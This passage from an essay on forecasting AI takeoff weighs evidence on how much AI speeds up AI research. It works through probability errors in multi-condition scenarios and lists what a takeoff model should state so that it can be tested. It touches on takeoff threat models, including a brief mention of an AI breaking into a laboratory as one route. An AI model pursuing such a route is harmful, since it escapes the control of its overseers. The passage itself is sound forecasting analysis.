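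The 9 per cent figure, however, depends on how much engineers say AI helps them. If they exaggerate, as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the true figure is lower. If METR is right about Anthropic, the figure for late 2026 may be higher. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Cunningham works at METR.

Cotra points out that naively extrapolating METR's result, with the acceleration compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. The 9 per cent estimate is evidence against such compounding, and one year of faster progress is too little data to show which kind of loop produced it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its view several times as it received more information and is not confident in this conclusion.

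Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. It finds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts had implied. The data hardly include Anthropic, so they do not contradict METR directly, but they suggest that scores on well-specified tasks overstate progress on messy work. The research needed for an assembler or an upload is very messy.

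Forecasters in the 1990s mostly expected advances too soon, but some recent forecasters have underestimated the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### Two mistakes with probabilities

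People tend to overrate the probability of scenarios that need many things to happen. Each condition sounds likely, and added details make the scenario feel more probable because it is easier to imagine, although each one lowers the actual probability. If a scenario needs five independent conditions and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With Brown's six conditions, it would be about 12 per cent.

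In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that professional forecasters, too, judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the combination can't happen without the suspension.

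The opposite mistake is to overlook other routes to the same result. If there are five independent routes to a takeoff, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. Showing that Brown's laboratory break-in is unlikely therefore does little to rule out a takeoff, because an AI's owners could give it a laboratory.

Both calculations assume independence. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the scenario would have a 70 per cent chance instead of 17. If the five routes all depended on the same assumption, the chance that at least one of them worked could be as low as 20 per cent instead of 67.

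People can make both mistakes about the strong claim, because it has many conditions but also allows indirect routes. Suppose each of the six direct links has the same chance of being fast, independent of the others. The table shows the chance that all six are fast, the chance that the strong claim holds once we allow indirect routes, and the chance that AI alone leads quickly to both nanotechnology and uploads.

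| Chance that each link is fast | All six links fast | Strong claim holds | AI leads quickly to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 7% | 22% |
| 50% | 2% | 28% | 50% |
| 70% | 12% | 63% | 78% |
| 90% | 53% | 95% | 97% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all six links, at 70 per cent each, gives 12 per cent, about a fifth of the correct answer. The last column matters most now that AI has come first. Its values are higher because the outcome it covers needs no fast link back to AI.

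The real links are not independent, and this matters most for assemblers. Only two direct links lead to nanotechnology, one from AI and one from uploads, and both depend on the same slow laboratory work. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of being fast and they were independent, the chance that at least one was fast would be 91 per cent. Because they share the laboratory work, the second link adds little to the first's 70 per cent. A realistic estimate therefore has to start with how long the experiments take.

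### What a model should state

Sarma and colleagues found that forecasting of advanced AI has few resolved forecasts to learn from and little independent checking of influential models. They recommend that outside groups attack a model's main assumptions and compare its predictions with events. That is possible only if the modeller has written down enough to be wrong. For a model of mutual bootstrapping, this would include:

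- A value for each link, with a range. "AI helps nanotechnology" is not a value. "Each extra point on this index raises research productivity by 9 per cent" is one, and other people can try to measure it.
- The source of each value. A measurement, a comparison with another industry and a guess deserve different amounts of trust, and so do figures from outsiders and figures from a company about itself. For AI research, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
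- The date expected without the link, as Yudkowsky gave in 1999.
- The shortest time for one round of improvement, and the experiment or construction project that sets it.
- The event that starts the clock, and a result that would count against the value. A modeller might say that an AI able to run a chemistry laboratory alone will produce a working assembler within five years, and that the link is too strong in the model if it has not.

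Sarma and colleagues suggest some tests of the last kind. If AI systems could complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners who expect slow progress would have to reconsider. Since these tests can only count against slow progress, people who expect a fast takeoff should name equally clear results that would change their minds, such as AI taking over most AI research while brain mapping and mechanosynthesis continue at their old pace.
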